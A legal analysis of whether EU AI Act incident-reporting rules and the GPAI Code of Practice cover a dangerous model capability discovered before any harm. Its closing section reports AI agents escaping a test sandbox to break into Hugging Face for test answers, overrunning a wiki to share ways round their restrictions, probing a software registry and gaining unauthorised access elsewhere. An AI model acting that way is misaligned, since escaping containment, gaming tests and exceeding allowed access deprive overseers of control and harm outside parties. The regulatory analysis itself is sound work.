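The Court of Justice of the European Union usually interprets a provision by considering its wording, its context (the surrounding text and related laws) and its objectives, as it repeated in its 2023 judgment in Case C-340/21, about a data leak at the Bulgarian tax authority. Lawyers call interpretation by objectives a purposive reading. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of another part of the Code, uses the same method and adds two general principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile* (French for "useful effect"). Proportionality means that a duty should go no further than its aim requires. *Effet utile* means that a court should prefer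 a reading that gives a provision some practical effect.

The Bulgarian case also shows how the Court combines these methods. The Court had to decide whether a successful cyberattack proves that the victim's security was inadequate. It started with the wording of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which requires security measures "appropriate" to the risk. From that wording, it concluded that an attack alone doesn't prove inadequate security. It then checked this conclusion against the law's context and purpose, citing several recitals that supported it. Recitals can help the Court interpret an article, but they create no duties of their own.

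A law's purpose matters most when its wording is ambiguous. The Court often chooses the reading that best serves that purpose, and sometimes reads a provision broadly to do so, but it can't give a provision a meaning that the words exclude. Anyone arguing that the June finding is reportable therefore has to show either that "leads to" can include harm that has not happened, or that the June test did lead to one of the four harms.

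### The aim of the rules for models

Chapter V of the Act, which regulates general-purpose AI models, exists largely because of what these models might do in future. Under Article 3(65), reasonably foreseeable effects are enough to create a systemic risk. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 110* lists among such risks "any actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" in relation to major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors. It adds that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and can arise at any point in its life. A dangerous ability that the provider discovers three months after release fits that description almost exactly.

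The purposive argument is that the reporting duty should be read in line with the rest of the chapter. If these models are regulated because of foreseeable harm, it makes little sense for the AI Office to learn of a danger only after harm has occurred. The Act's general aim supports this reading, since Article 1, in the copy kept by ETO AGORA, includes "a high level of protection" of health, safety and fundamental rights. So does the aim of incident reporting for high-risk systems, which the European Commission's *AI Act Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* describes as partly to "detect risks early".

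Legal scholars noticed the mismatch before the Act was in force. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) compares the foreseeable effects in recital 110 with the definition in Article 3(49), and finds it contradictory to use the same term, "serious incident", for models. However, it says lawmakers seem to have chosen to define a serious incident as a risk that has materialised, and it doesn't conclude that providers must report foreseeable harm.

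The best argument against the wider reading is recital 115, under which a provider should report if its model "causes a serious incident" despite its efforts at prevention. In the full text, given in the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 115*, an earlier sentence covers the duty to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks. Article 55(1) also separates the two, with risks in point (b) and incidents in point (c). The lawmakers therefore dealt with the real concern about foreseeable harm in point (b).

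A supporter of the wider reading could answer that duty (b) doesn't require the provider to tell anyone. That is a fair criticism of Article 55, but it doesn't show that the next duty fills the gap, particularly when the lawmakers had wording about possible harm available and left it out.

The reporting duty also remains useful with the harm requirement, whereas an argument from *effet utile* would need to show that the requirement makes it useless. Systemic risks are risks of harm on a very large scale. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* points out that recital 110 refers to major accidents and disruptions of whole sectors, which resemble what the OECD calls an "AI disaster". But the death of one person is enough for a serious incident, so a report on it could still warn the AI Office of a danger to thousands.

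The purposive argument also has to show that a capability amounts to a systemic risk before it can show that it amounts to a serious incident. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that advanced capabilities should not be enough even to classify a model as one with systemic risk, because a very capable model with near-perfect safeguards might not pose such a risk. If that is right, finding a dangerous capability doesn't automatically mean finding a systemic risk, still less a serious incident. The capability found in June does pose a risk, because the provider's customers have had the model since March, but the provider has to establish that by examining its safeguards and who has access.

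In the OECD's terms, the June finding would be a "hazard", not an incident, so the OECD's framework would not support a wider reading. An advocate might also cite that framework because Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* reports that the Commission wants its incident monitoring for high-risk systems to match it wherever possible.

The Commission has been willing to interpret the Act broadly on another point. After an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, lawyers disputed whether the Act applied, because it exempts research and testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that an unnamed Commission official told Euronews the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes from testing and "then it has an impact on the EU market". This is only indirect evidence about Article 3(49), because the official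 was discussing the testing exemption. Even this broad interpretation requires something to have happened outside the laboratory.

Commentators also see limits to the reporting duty that its purpose does not remove. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. If the aim of early warning were enough to make an event reportable, it would be hard to see why any worrying incident would fall outside the duty.

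### "Relevant information about serious incidents"

Another argument relies on the wording of Article 55(1)(c), which requires providers to keep track of, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents". The duty covers information, and much of the information that explains an incident exists before the incident occurs.

In the example of the July attack, in which a hospital patient dies, investigators will want to know what the June test showed, which safeguards were on and which customers had access. If the provider starts keeping records only after the death, some of that information may be gone. The Code of Practice accepts this, and one of its recitals supports keeping records before any incident occurs. The Act uses a single phrase for what providers must track and what they must report, so on the wider reading, if tracking has to begin in June, reporting does too.

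The first part of this argument is convincing, but the last step doesn't follow, because a duty to be ready to record what happens is different from a duty to report that something has happened. A factory may have to keep maintenance records for inspectors to use after an accident, but that doesn't mean it has to send them the records while the machines are running safely.

In ordinary language, too, information "about serious incidents" is information about incidents that have happened. Under recital 115, the provider should "keep track of the incident" once the model has caused one. The word "relevant" limits the duty only if there is an incident for the information to be relevant to. Otherwise the duty could cover almost anything a provider knows, including every test result and every new customer, because any of it might one day help to explain a disaster.

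*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, explains that providers may report what they know and record what is missing. This does not bring a harmless finding within the duty either, because even an incomplete report must describe an incident.

The words "relevant information" can still make a test result reportable in two situations. The first is when harm comes later. If the patient dies in July, the June results are relevant to that death, and the provider will have to include them in its report. The AI Office will then see how long the provider knew about the ability and what it did in the meantime. A provider that had deleted the test logs could be found in breach of its duty to keep track of and document such information.

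In the second situation, the harm has already happened. Suppose someone attacked a hospital in April, a patient died, and nobody could work out how the attackers had found the flaw they used. In June, the provider's testers see the model find the same flaw, and old records show that a customer had asked it to do so in April. The provider must report the finding without undue delay because it is information about an existing serious incident.

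### Fear as a harm

If the June test has to lead to harm, one could look for that harm in people's reactions to it. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in the Bulgarian case that fear of possible misuse of personal data can "in itself" be non-material damage, meaning damage other than loss of money or property, according to its press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-340/21* (2023). *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* mentions this ruling when discussing how to judge an incident's seriousness, but does not claim that fear alone makes an incident serious.

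A bolder lawyer might argue that a well-founded fear shared by many people is already a harm, even if no attack ever follows. Millions of people use the software in which the model found flaws, and some depend on it for their medical care. They would have good reason to be afraid if they knew what the model could do. The Commission's draft guidance accepts that serious psychological illness can be serious harm to health.

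The Bulgarian case is a poor basis for a wider reading. The people who sued were afraid of what might happen next, but criminals had already broken into the tax authority's system, and personal data on millions of people were on the internet. In June, by contrast, the model attacked copies of software on a closed network, and nobody outside the company lost control of anything.

The two laws also serve different purposes. In the Bulgarian case, people sought compensation from an organisation that held their data, and the Court had to decide what kinds of damage it might have to pay for. Article 3(49) of the AI Act identifies events that a company must report. Limb (a) requires "serious harm to a person's health", whereas the GDPR refers simply to damage. In *C-300/21* (2023), a case against the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people can claim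 compensation only if a breach of the GDPR has caused damage, but that national law may not require the damage to reach a certain level of seriousness. A fear that qualifies under the GDPR might therefore be far less serious than the harm limb (a) requires.

A later judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *BL v MediaMarktSaturn Hagen-Iserlohn GmbH* (2024), helps the wider reading even less. As National Law Review's *Compensation under GDPR* recounts, an employee of a German electronics shop mistakenly gave a customer's contract documents to a man who had jumped the queue. The shop noticed and returned the papers within half an hour. In a passage quoted by activeMind.legal, the Court held that a "purely hypothetical risk" of misuse cannot lead to compensation. It explained that the risk is hypothetical if no third party has taken note of the data. The June finding is closer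 to this case than to the Bulgarian one, because nobody outside the company knows about the ability.

Treating public fear as harm would also be odd in practice, because a provider that kept the finding to itself would have no harm to report. The duty would begin only when the news got out, and by then the AI Office could learn of it from the press. If somebody then became seriously ill from anxiety, that would be actual harm, and there could be a real dispute about whether the model or the publicity had caused it. But the June finding alone would still not be a serious incident.

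### A mistaken risk assessment as a breach of fundamental-rights law

Of the four harms in Article 3(49), the one in limb (c) is the most likely to make the June finding reportable, because a breach of fundamental-rights law is enough, without any injury or damage. No named author seems to have applied limb (c) to a newly found capability, but the argument would run as follows.

The AI Act is itself EU law, and Article 1 lists protecting fundamental rights among its aims. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate its model and assess systemic risks, which include foreseeable effects on fundamental rights. In March, the provider released the model after tests that badly underestimated its ability to attack software. If those tests were inadequate, the provider infringed an Article 55 obligation intended to protect fundamental rights, which satisfies limb (c) even though no one was harmed.

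The most direct reply is that the incident has to lead to the infringement. If the provider infringed the Act, it did so in March, when it relied on inadequate tests. The June test revealed the mistake but didn't cause it. Under the Commission's draft guidance, causation depends on whether the harm would have occurred without the incident. The March assessment would have been just as bad if the provider had never run the June test.

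A careful lawyer would therefore argue that the incident is the hidden ability itself, a malfunction the model has had since March. Without it, the provider's assessment would have been accurate. This corrects the order of events, but the ability still doesn't cause an infringement. Article 55(1)(a) requires the provider to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods. Whether it did so depends on how it tested, not on what the model could do, so a provider can comply and still miss an ability.

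The Court's reasoning in the Bulgarian case supports this by analogy. The Court held that the GDPR's security rules set up a system for managing the risk of a breach rather than eliminating it. An organisation that has suffered a successful attack must therefore have a chance to show that its measures were appropriate. Similarly, a test that missed something does not prove that the provider broke the rules on testing. The analogy is imperfect because the two laws impose different duties, but both require a company to manage risk without guaranteeing success.

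If the infringement instead began in June, it would come from the provider's inaction. Once the provider knows about the ability, it has to reduce the risk, and if it does nothing it will soon infringe Article 55(1)(b). This would also make the reporting duty strange, because a provider would have to report itself only if it had ignored the finding.

The argument would also make the reporting duty too broad. Article 1 describes the purpose of the whole Act. If that made every obligation in the Act one that is "intended to protect fundamental rights", leaving a page out of the technical documentation could be a serious incident. Failing to report that incident would be another serious incident, which the provider would also have to report. Lawmakers can't have meant that. A more sensible reading limits limb (c) to rules that protect people's rights more directly, such as those against discrimination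 or the misuse of personal data.

Commentators seem to read it this way. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) considers a case in which OpenAI's agents took over a little-used German wiki. Hennis went through the harms in Article 3(49) and found no published account of a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. He did not suggest that a flaw in OpenAI's own risk assessment might count as such a breach.

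Even so, limb (c) comes closest to covering a finding that has harmed nobody. To rely on it, a regulator would have to identify a specific obligation that protects fundamental rights and show that the model's incident or malfunction led to an actual infringement of that obligation. If the Court accepted the Commission's draft guidance, the interference with people's rights would also have to be significant and large-scale.

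A different discovery in June might meet those conditions. Suppose the testers found that the model could recite private medical details about thousands of real people from its training data, and the provider's records showed that customers had been receiving such details since March. Even if nobody had lost a job or fallen ill as a result, the disclosures could satisfy limb (c) if they broke data protection law, and the provider would probably have to report them. One of the harms listed in Article 3(49) would then have occurred, so no wider reading would be needed. By contrast, the model can have the ability to write cyberattacks without anyone's rights having been infringed.

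### Why a fine needs a clear legal basis

All four arguments face a further difficulty, because the Commission can fine a provider that fails to report. Under the principle of legal certainty, EU law requires penalties to have a clear and unambiguous legal basis, even outside criminal law. Companies must be able to tell from the rules what they have to do before an authority punishes them for not doing it.

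Legal certainty doesn't require lawmakers to define every word. A court can clarify vague terms such as "serious harm" case by case, and it can expect large companies to take legal advice. But to adopt the wider reading, the Court would have to go beyond clarifying a term and change a definition that requires an event to lead to harm into one that includes events that might lead to harm.

A wider reading would have to say which findings count. All of the most advanced models can do something dangerous to some degree, and Article 3(49) neither lists dangerous capabilities nor says how strong one has to be. Testing may also reveal an ability gradually. If the model finds one flaw in the first week of June, five in the second and forty in the third, it's unclear when the provider would have to report "without undue delay". Under the harm requirement, the provider at least knows to look for a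 death, an injury or another harm listed in Article 3(49).

The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks in Article 55(1)(b) is just as vague, and the Commission can impose fines for breaching that too. But its wording clearly covers risks, so a provider knows that it has to deal with them, even if it is unsure how much is enough. Article 55(1)(c) gives it no comparable warning that it must report a risk.

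Researchers sometimes use the word "incident" more broadly. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) compares several definitions. One of them, from a public collection of cases called the AI Incident Database, covers "an alleged harm or near harm event". A report by Dixon and Frase (2025) also counts near misses as incidents. These definitions suit people who want to learn from as many cases as possible, but they don't determine what the AI Act requires of a provider, because the Act has its own definition.

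The Commission would also struggle to show that the provider was at least negligent, as a fine requires, if the provider had relied on the Commission's own guidelines, which keep the words "leads to". Even if the Court later adopted a wider reading, the provider would have a strong defence against a fine for not reporting the finding before the judgment. If the Commission thought the provider had responded badly to the finding, it would have a better case under Article 55(1)(b), where it could examine what the provider did to reduce the risk without having to prove that anyone was harmed.

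## Does the Code of Practice's incident commitment reach further than the Act?

A voluntary code can't change Article 3(49), but a company can promise more than the law requires. If signatories of the Code of Practice have promised to report dangerous findings as well as serious incidents, a signatory would be committed to sending the AI Office a report in June even though the Act doesn't require one. The reporting promise is in Commitment 9 of the safety and security chapter (Samwald et al.), which covers how signatories find, document and report serious incidents.

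The commitment's opening sentence follows Article 55(1)(c) closely. Signatories commit to keeping track of, documenting and reporting "relevant information about serious incidents" and possible corrective measures, without undue delay. They also commit to doing this "along the entire model lifecycle" and to providing resources in proportion to the incident's severity and their model's involvement in it.

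The Code's reference to the lifecycle may extend its commitment to models still in development. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, reads Article 55(1)(c) itself as applying only to providers of models already on the market. The difference matters for accidents during testing before release, but not in June, because the model has been on the market since March. It also doesn't change what counts as a serious incident.

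### How signatories find incidents and what they report

Under Measure 9.1, signatories consider using post-market monitoring methods, which track how a model behaves after release. They also review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They tell customers, users and companies that build on the model how to report serious incidents to the signatory or to the authorities. In the July example, the provider might first learn of the hospital attack from a newspaper or from the hospital's software supplier.

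Most of these sources describe harm that has already happened, but a research paper or monitoring may show that a released model has a dangerous ability nobody has yet misused. At a meeting with signatories on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed how information about models' real-world use and behaviour could complement tests before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Signatories will therefore find some dangerous capabilities through the searches they have promised. Measure 9.1 only covers where to look, though, so a signatory must still decide whether what it found is a serious incident.

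Measure 9.2 lists nine items that signatories must report, to the best of their knowledge. The table shows what a provider might enter after the hospital attack, and what it could enter if it tried to use the same list for the June test.

| Item in Measure 9.2 | Hospital attack in July | Test in June |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start and end dates | Dates of the attack | Dates of the test, though the ability may go back to March |
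| 2. Resulting harm and victim | Death of a patient | None |
| 3. Chain of events that led to the incident | From the criminal's first request to the postponed operation | Nothing to trace back from |
| 4. Model involved | The model | The model |
| 5. Material showing its involvement | Usage records and the attack code | Test logs |
| 6. The signatory's response | Closing the criminal's account | Restricting access to the ability |
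| 7. Recommendations to the authorities | Warn other hospitals | Warn the software's makers |
| 8. Root cause analysis | Which outputs the criminal used, and how the safeguards failed | Why earlier tests missed the ability |
| 9. Patterns found in monitoring | Similar requests from other customers | Similar requests, if there were any |

The provider could complete most of the list in June, and the AI Office would find some of the answers useful. But the second item, "the resulting harm and the victim or affected group of the serious incident", presupposes that someone has been harmed.

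Under Measure 9.2, signatories that "do not yet have certain relevant information" record that in their report. This allowance covers facts that exist but that the provider hasn't established, such as how many patients an attack affected. In June, there is no victim to identify, so the allowance doesn't support the argument a lawyer might make that the provider can write "none".

The Code's glossary contains the same assumption that harm has occurred. A serious incident is "resolved" once the signatory has taken corrective measures "to rectify the harm, if possible", and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. The words "if possible" allow for harm that can't be undone, such as a death, and would be a strange way to provide for incidents that caused no harm.

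The ninth item includes data on near misses, but only as background to a serious incident that has occurred. Commitment 9 mentions near misses nowhere else. The drafters had a term for events that almost caused harm, but did not make those events reportable by themselves. Measure 2.1, on identifying risks, could suggest that signatories must also report near misses, because it refers to "information about serious incidents and near misses (pursuant to Commitment 9)".

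### Deadlines and record-keeping

Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay". Measure 9.3 turns this into four deadlines for a first report, depending on what the model's involvement "directly or indirectly" led to:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a "serious cybersecurity breach", including "(self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks";
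- ten days for a person's death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The deadlines run from the day the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. They also apply if the signatory only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the result. As in the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems, the suspicion concerns the causal link, so a death, a disruption or another listed result must still have occurred. Signatories may miss a deadline in "exceptional circumstances", which the measure does not describe.

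Suppose the provider learns on 1 September that a criminal used its model in the July hospital attack. Because the criminal used it for a cyberattack, the five-day deadline applies, and the provider must send a first report with items 1 to 7 of the list by 6 September. The root cause analysis and the monitoring patterns can follow. While the incident is unresolved, the provider sends an update at least every four weeks, so the next one is due by 4 October. If it resolves the incident on 20 October, it must send a final report with all nine items within 60 days, by 19 December.

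Measure 9.4 requires signatories to keep their documentation for at least five years from its date or the date of the incident, whichever is later. The signatory must keep the June results for longer, whether or not an incident follows. Under Measure 10.1, signatories keep detailed descriptions of the evaluations they carry out under the chapter, including the results, for at least ten years after the model's release. They must give these to the AI Office on request, so a signatory that doesn't report the June test must still be able to show the Office what it found.

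### Must a cybersecurity breach cause harm?

Three of the four deadlines correspond to harms in Article 3(49), but the five-day deadline for security breaches does not. Someone can steal a model's weights (its parameters) without causing any of those harms. Either signatories have promised to report such breaches in addition to the incidents covered by the Act, or the measure only sets a faster deadline for breaches that are already serious incidents.

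The wording of the deadline favours treating a serious breach as a separate category. A first report is due if the model's involvement "led to" one of the listed results, and the list includes a serious breach in the same way as a death. The glossary defines exfiltration as access to a model's weights, or their transfer, "from their secure storage" by an unauthorised actor or by the model itself, and doesn't mention consequences. The law firm act legal also lists breaches next to deaths and injuries in its summary of the deadlines, without mentioning a need for further harm.

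The rest of the commitment favours the narrower reading. Measure 9.3 is titled "Reporting timelines", and signatories commit to reporting serious incidents. The first report must include the items in Measure 9.2, which all concern "the serious incident" and include the resulting harm.

The five-day deadline would still have an effect without a separate category, although supporters of one might argue that it would be pointless because any breach that caused one of the four harms would already have a deadline. If a cyberattack caused a death, the signatory would have to report within five days instead of ten, and if it caused serious damage to property, within five instead of fifteen. The shorter deadline makes sense because attackers can quickly reuse the same method.

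The choice between the readings matters if, for example, someone steals a copy of the model's weights but no harm has yet followed. If the theft falls under a separate category, the provider must report it within five days. On the narrower reading, the provider has nothing to report under Commitment 9 until the theft leads to one of the four harms, which could take months or never happen.

### The glossary and recital (i)

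The European Commission's October 2026 study of Commitment 8, which covers who within a company is responsible for risk, interprets the Code using the methods courts apply to laws. For the five-day deadline, the wording, context and purpose support different readings, and two of the Code's own rules seem to conflict.

Under the glossary, any term in the chapter that is defined in Article 3 of the Act has the Act's definition, which prevails "in the event of any alternative and/or competing interpretation". "Serious incident" is one of those terms, so signatories can't give it a wider meaning just because that would be useful.

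The final glossary's rule is stricter than an earlier draft's. The opening statement of the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also took the Act as its guide, but allowed the Code's own context and definitions to indicate a different meaning. Under that rule, one could have argued that the five-day deadline showed that "serious incident" has a wider meaning in the Code than in the Act. The final glossary rules out that argument by giving priority to the Act.

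Recital (i) supports the other side. In it, signatories recognise that all commitments should be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and that "purposive interpretation" is particularly important because AI develops quickly. They also accept that the chapter should be read in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the Act.

Model theft is relevant to that aim because the provider can't recall a stolen copy or install new safeguards on it, and the thief can try to remove the old ones. Arnold and Llerena (2026), writing about American state laws in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that the law should make model theft reportable "even in the absence of harm", because governments learn little new from reports limited to massive harm.

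The chapter's chairs and vice-chairs drafted it on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, according to their statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Reports of serious breaches from so few companies would hardly overwhelm the AI Office. The Office's guidelines, published in the same month as the Code, also treat serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable, and recital (i) tells signatories to follow such guidance.

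The glossary's more specific rule should determine what "serious incident" means, but it doesn't settle whether signatories have promised to report anything else. Article 3 doesn't define "serious cybersecurity breach", so a signatory can give "serious incident" its statutory meaning and still accept that it has promised to report breaches. Both readings are defensible. Given the AI Office's view, a signatory would be unwise to leave stolen weights unreported just because no one has been hurt yet.

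The Commission fines providers for breaking the Act, so to fine one over a harmless cybersecurity breach, it would have to show that Article 55(1)(c) itself covers such breaches. The Act's text gives little support for that reading. In recital 115, as the data protection firm DATUREX reproduces it, the sentence on reporting concerns serious incidents, and cybersecurity comes afterwards as a further duty to protect the model.

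### Could recital (i) cover the June finding?

Even the wider reading of the five-day deadline requires a breach. In June, the model attacked copies of software on a network the provider had set up for the purpose, and nobody gained access to anything without permission. If the model had used one of the flaws to copy its own weights to a computer outside the company, that would have been self-exfiltration, and a signatory should assume it would have five days to report it.

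A bolder argument would use recital (i) to apply Commitment 9 to the discovery of a dangerous capability itself, since early reports of such capabilities help to mitigate systemic risks. The glossary is a much greater obstacle to this argument because, although Measure 9.3 mentions cybersecurity breaches, Commitment 9 does not mention newly found capabilities.

Samwald and colleagues, who drafted the chapter, covered such capabilities outside Commitment 9. Appendix 1 lists "offensive cyber capabilities" among the sources of systemic risk, and its description of cyber risk includes "automated vulnerability discovery" and "exploit generation", which the testers saw in June. Under Measure 7.6, signatories must update their Model Report if new developments suggest that their risk assessment is "materially inaccurate". The AI Office should therefore learn of the June finding through the updated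 Model Report, so achieving the Code's aim doesn't require a broad purposive reading of Commitment 9.

### Records before an incident, and admissions

Recital (j) explains why a commitment about incidents also involves work before any incident. Information that could explain a serious incident is often scattered across a company, and may have been lost or overwritten by the time the company learns of it. Signatories therefore recognise that they can't track, document and report relevant information "only in retrospect".

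The recital's conclusion is narrower than that sentence, which could support early reporting if read alone because "report" is one of its three verbs. The conclusion justifies processes to "keep track of and document relevant information before serious incidents occur", but doesn't mention reporting. The provider should keep the June logs in case they later help to explain an attack, but the recital gives it no reason to send them to the AI Office as an incident report.

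Signatories also recognise in recital (j) that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". act legal compares this with data protection law, under which reporting a data breach to the authorities does not automatically lead to a penalty, but adds that it is unclear whether the principle will hold in practice. The recital doesn't give providers immunity: if the root cause analysis showed that a provider's tests before release were careless, the Commission could examine whether the provider had broken Article 55(1)(a).

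The assurance makes it easier for providers to report doubtful cases. OpenAI filed a report about its agents' takeover of a German wiki, although TNW notes that nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. A provider could also choose to report the June finding. But recital (j) refers only to reports of serious incidents, so it would be wise to state that the provider is sharing the finding voluntarily and does not consider it a serious incident.

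### The reporting template

The Commission's template of 4 November 2025 doesn't extend the commitment. Its fields follow the information required by Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). A provider that used it for the June test would therefore face the same difficulty with the harm and the victim. In any case, a reporting form can't determine which events are serious incidents.

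The template also lacks a field that act legal would have expected, to show whether a report is the initial, an intermediate or the final one, since signatories have to send all three.

According to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025), the Commission said the template would help providers comply with the Code. Digital Policy Alert describes it more broadly, as a way to demonstrate compliance with Article 55(1)(c). By that description, a provider that has not signed the Code can use it too.

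### Providers that have not signed

A provider that has not signed the Code still has to report serious incidents. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists this among the duties that the Act itself imposes on providers of models with systemic risk. Meta, which has not signed, therefore has the same legal duty as Google, which has.

The deadlines in Measure 9.3 do not bind a provider that has not signed the Code. Such a provider must still report "without undue delay", and the AI Office will probably use the Code as a point of comparison. If the provider took a month to report a death, it would have to explain why it needed three times as long as signatories are allowed.

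If someone stole the provider's model weights but caused no further harm, the AI Office could not accuse the provider of breaking a commitment under Measure 9.3. It would have to rely on its own interpretation of Article 55(1)(c), and the provider could answer that the theft had led to none of the harms in Article 3(49).

A provider does not have to send a serious incident report for the June finding, whether or not it has signed the Code. Only signatories have promised to update their Model Reports and give the AI Office the new versions. Other providers must still assess and reduce the risk under Article 55(1), but the Office may not hear about the finding unless it asks.

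## What have the cases of 2026 shown about the threshold, and about testing?

The first four events to test the reporting duty became public between July and September 2026. In each, AI agents (programs in which a model works through a long task without a person guiding every step) did things on outside computers that their developer had not intended. OpenAI had built the agents in three, and Anthropic in the fourth. All four events took place before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, but the duty to report had applied since August 2025.

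### Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents responsible were its own. As Arnold and Llerena recount, the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access and with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The test was very like the June example, except that OpenAI's models got out and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test.

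The effects on outsiders were modest, as far as anyone has shown. The models compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), a machine-written summary of press coverage, says they also got into four other platforms, caused disruption and took data. An earlier machine-written summary, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), says they stole no customer data. Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited, and nobody was physically hurt.

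OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. In the European Commission's first public reaction, on 31 July, senior officials said that AI developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks (Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026)). This general comment leaves open whether the break-in was a serious incident.

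### The German wiki

In spring 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents took over DSEwiki, a little-used German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. They left about 18,000 messages, exchanging answers to test questions and tips for getting round their restrictions, according to AFP's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). The agents stole nothing, and TNW found that nobody had demonstrated measurable harm.

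Outside researchers published their account on 4 September. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*), although the company's leadership had known for weeks. OpenAI said it had treated the wiki episode as "misalignment", meaning that a model behaves in ways its developer did not want, and the Hugging Face episode as a conventional security incident (TNW, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). These internal labels have no legal effect, but they may still matter in practice, because a company's security staff are used to asking whether an event has to be reported and its alignment researchers may not be.

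Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the wiki to the AI Office. Asked about it on 7 September, a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said "We have indeed received an incident report", according to AFP. Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* states explicitly that the report was about the German website. TNW relied on Reuters, and Hennis on the same statement by Regnier, so neither is independent confirmation.

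On 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated the opposite, that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face incident but not the wiki one. Euractiv doesn't attribute this claim to anyone, but it links to its own earlier article about the Commission's warning that incident reports are "not just a tick-box". Regnier used that phrase on 7 September, so both versions may go back to the same remarks. In the quoted remarks, Regnier doesn't specify which incident the report concerned, and the Commission already had a report about Hugging Face, so journalists could have understood the answer differently.

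Reuters' version is better supported because it is specific and attributed to a Commission spokesperson, and AFP understood the answer the same way. OpenAI therefore probably did report the wiki. But neither the Commission nor OpenAI appears to have resolved the contradiction, so this conclusion could be wrong.

Even if Reuters is right, the filing reveals little about the threshold, because the Commission has not disclosed when it received the report or which provision OpenAI filed it under. Regnier told reporters that the Commission was "looking into it" and that it had seen "many losses of control recently".

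### RubyGems

The RubyGems episode happened in May 2026 and became public on 11 September, again through independent security researchers. RubyGems is an online registry from which programmers download software components. According to the researchers, as summarised by Euractiv, OpenAI's agents targeted the registry and, among other things, tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI says the agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. The company could not confirm that they had tried to exploit anything. The effect on outsiders is therefore disputed, and there may have been none.

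OpenAI sent no formal report in this case. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the episode and was in contact with the company but had not received a report. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, treats this as an admission by Brussels that OpenAI failed to submit a report the Act required, and Euractiv's opening sentence can be read the same way. But the spokesperson is recorded as confirming in detail only that no report had arrived. Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before the duty applies.

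Euractiv also suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incidents" rather narrowly, since it reported only the gravest of its known incidents. That is plausible if OpenAI didn't report the wiki. If it did, it reported an event with no measurable harm and left out one whose facts it disputes, which looks more like the lack of a settled policy than a narrow reading of the law. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed further cases of misalignment and announced an internal framework for reporting such incidents faster.

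### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic reviewed its own past tests in late July, days after OpenAI's announcement, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that Anthropic found one of its models had gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations. There is no public evidence that these intrusions caused death, injury or lasting damage.

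Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but neither side appears to have said whether they included a serious incident report under Article 55. The Commission officials who spoke on 31 July were responding to both this case and Hugging Face, and made the same general point about monitoring.

### Was any of these events a serious incident?

Even the Hugging Face break-in is hard to match to one of the four harms in Article 3(49). Nobody died or was injured. The disruption was not irreversible, so it would not qualify even if a site for sharing AI models counted as critical infrastructure. A breach of data protection law might satisfy limb (c), but the available accounts mention no stolen customer data. That leaves serious harm to property, which would depend on what the models did to Hugging Face's systems and how much the repairs cost. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta,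 2026) concludes that the definition arguably does not cover the attack, and that it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report it.

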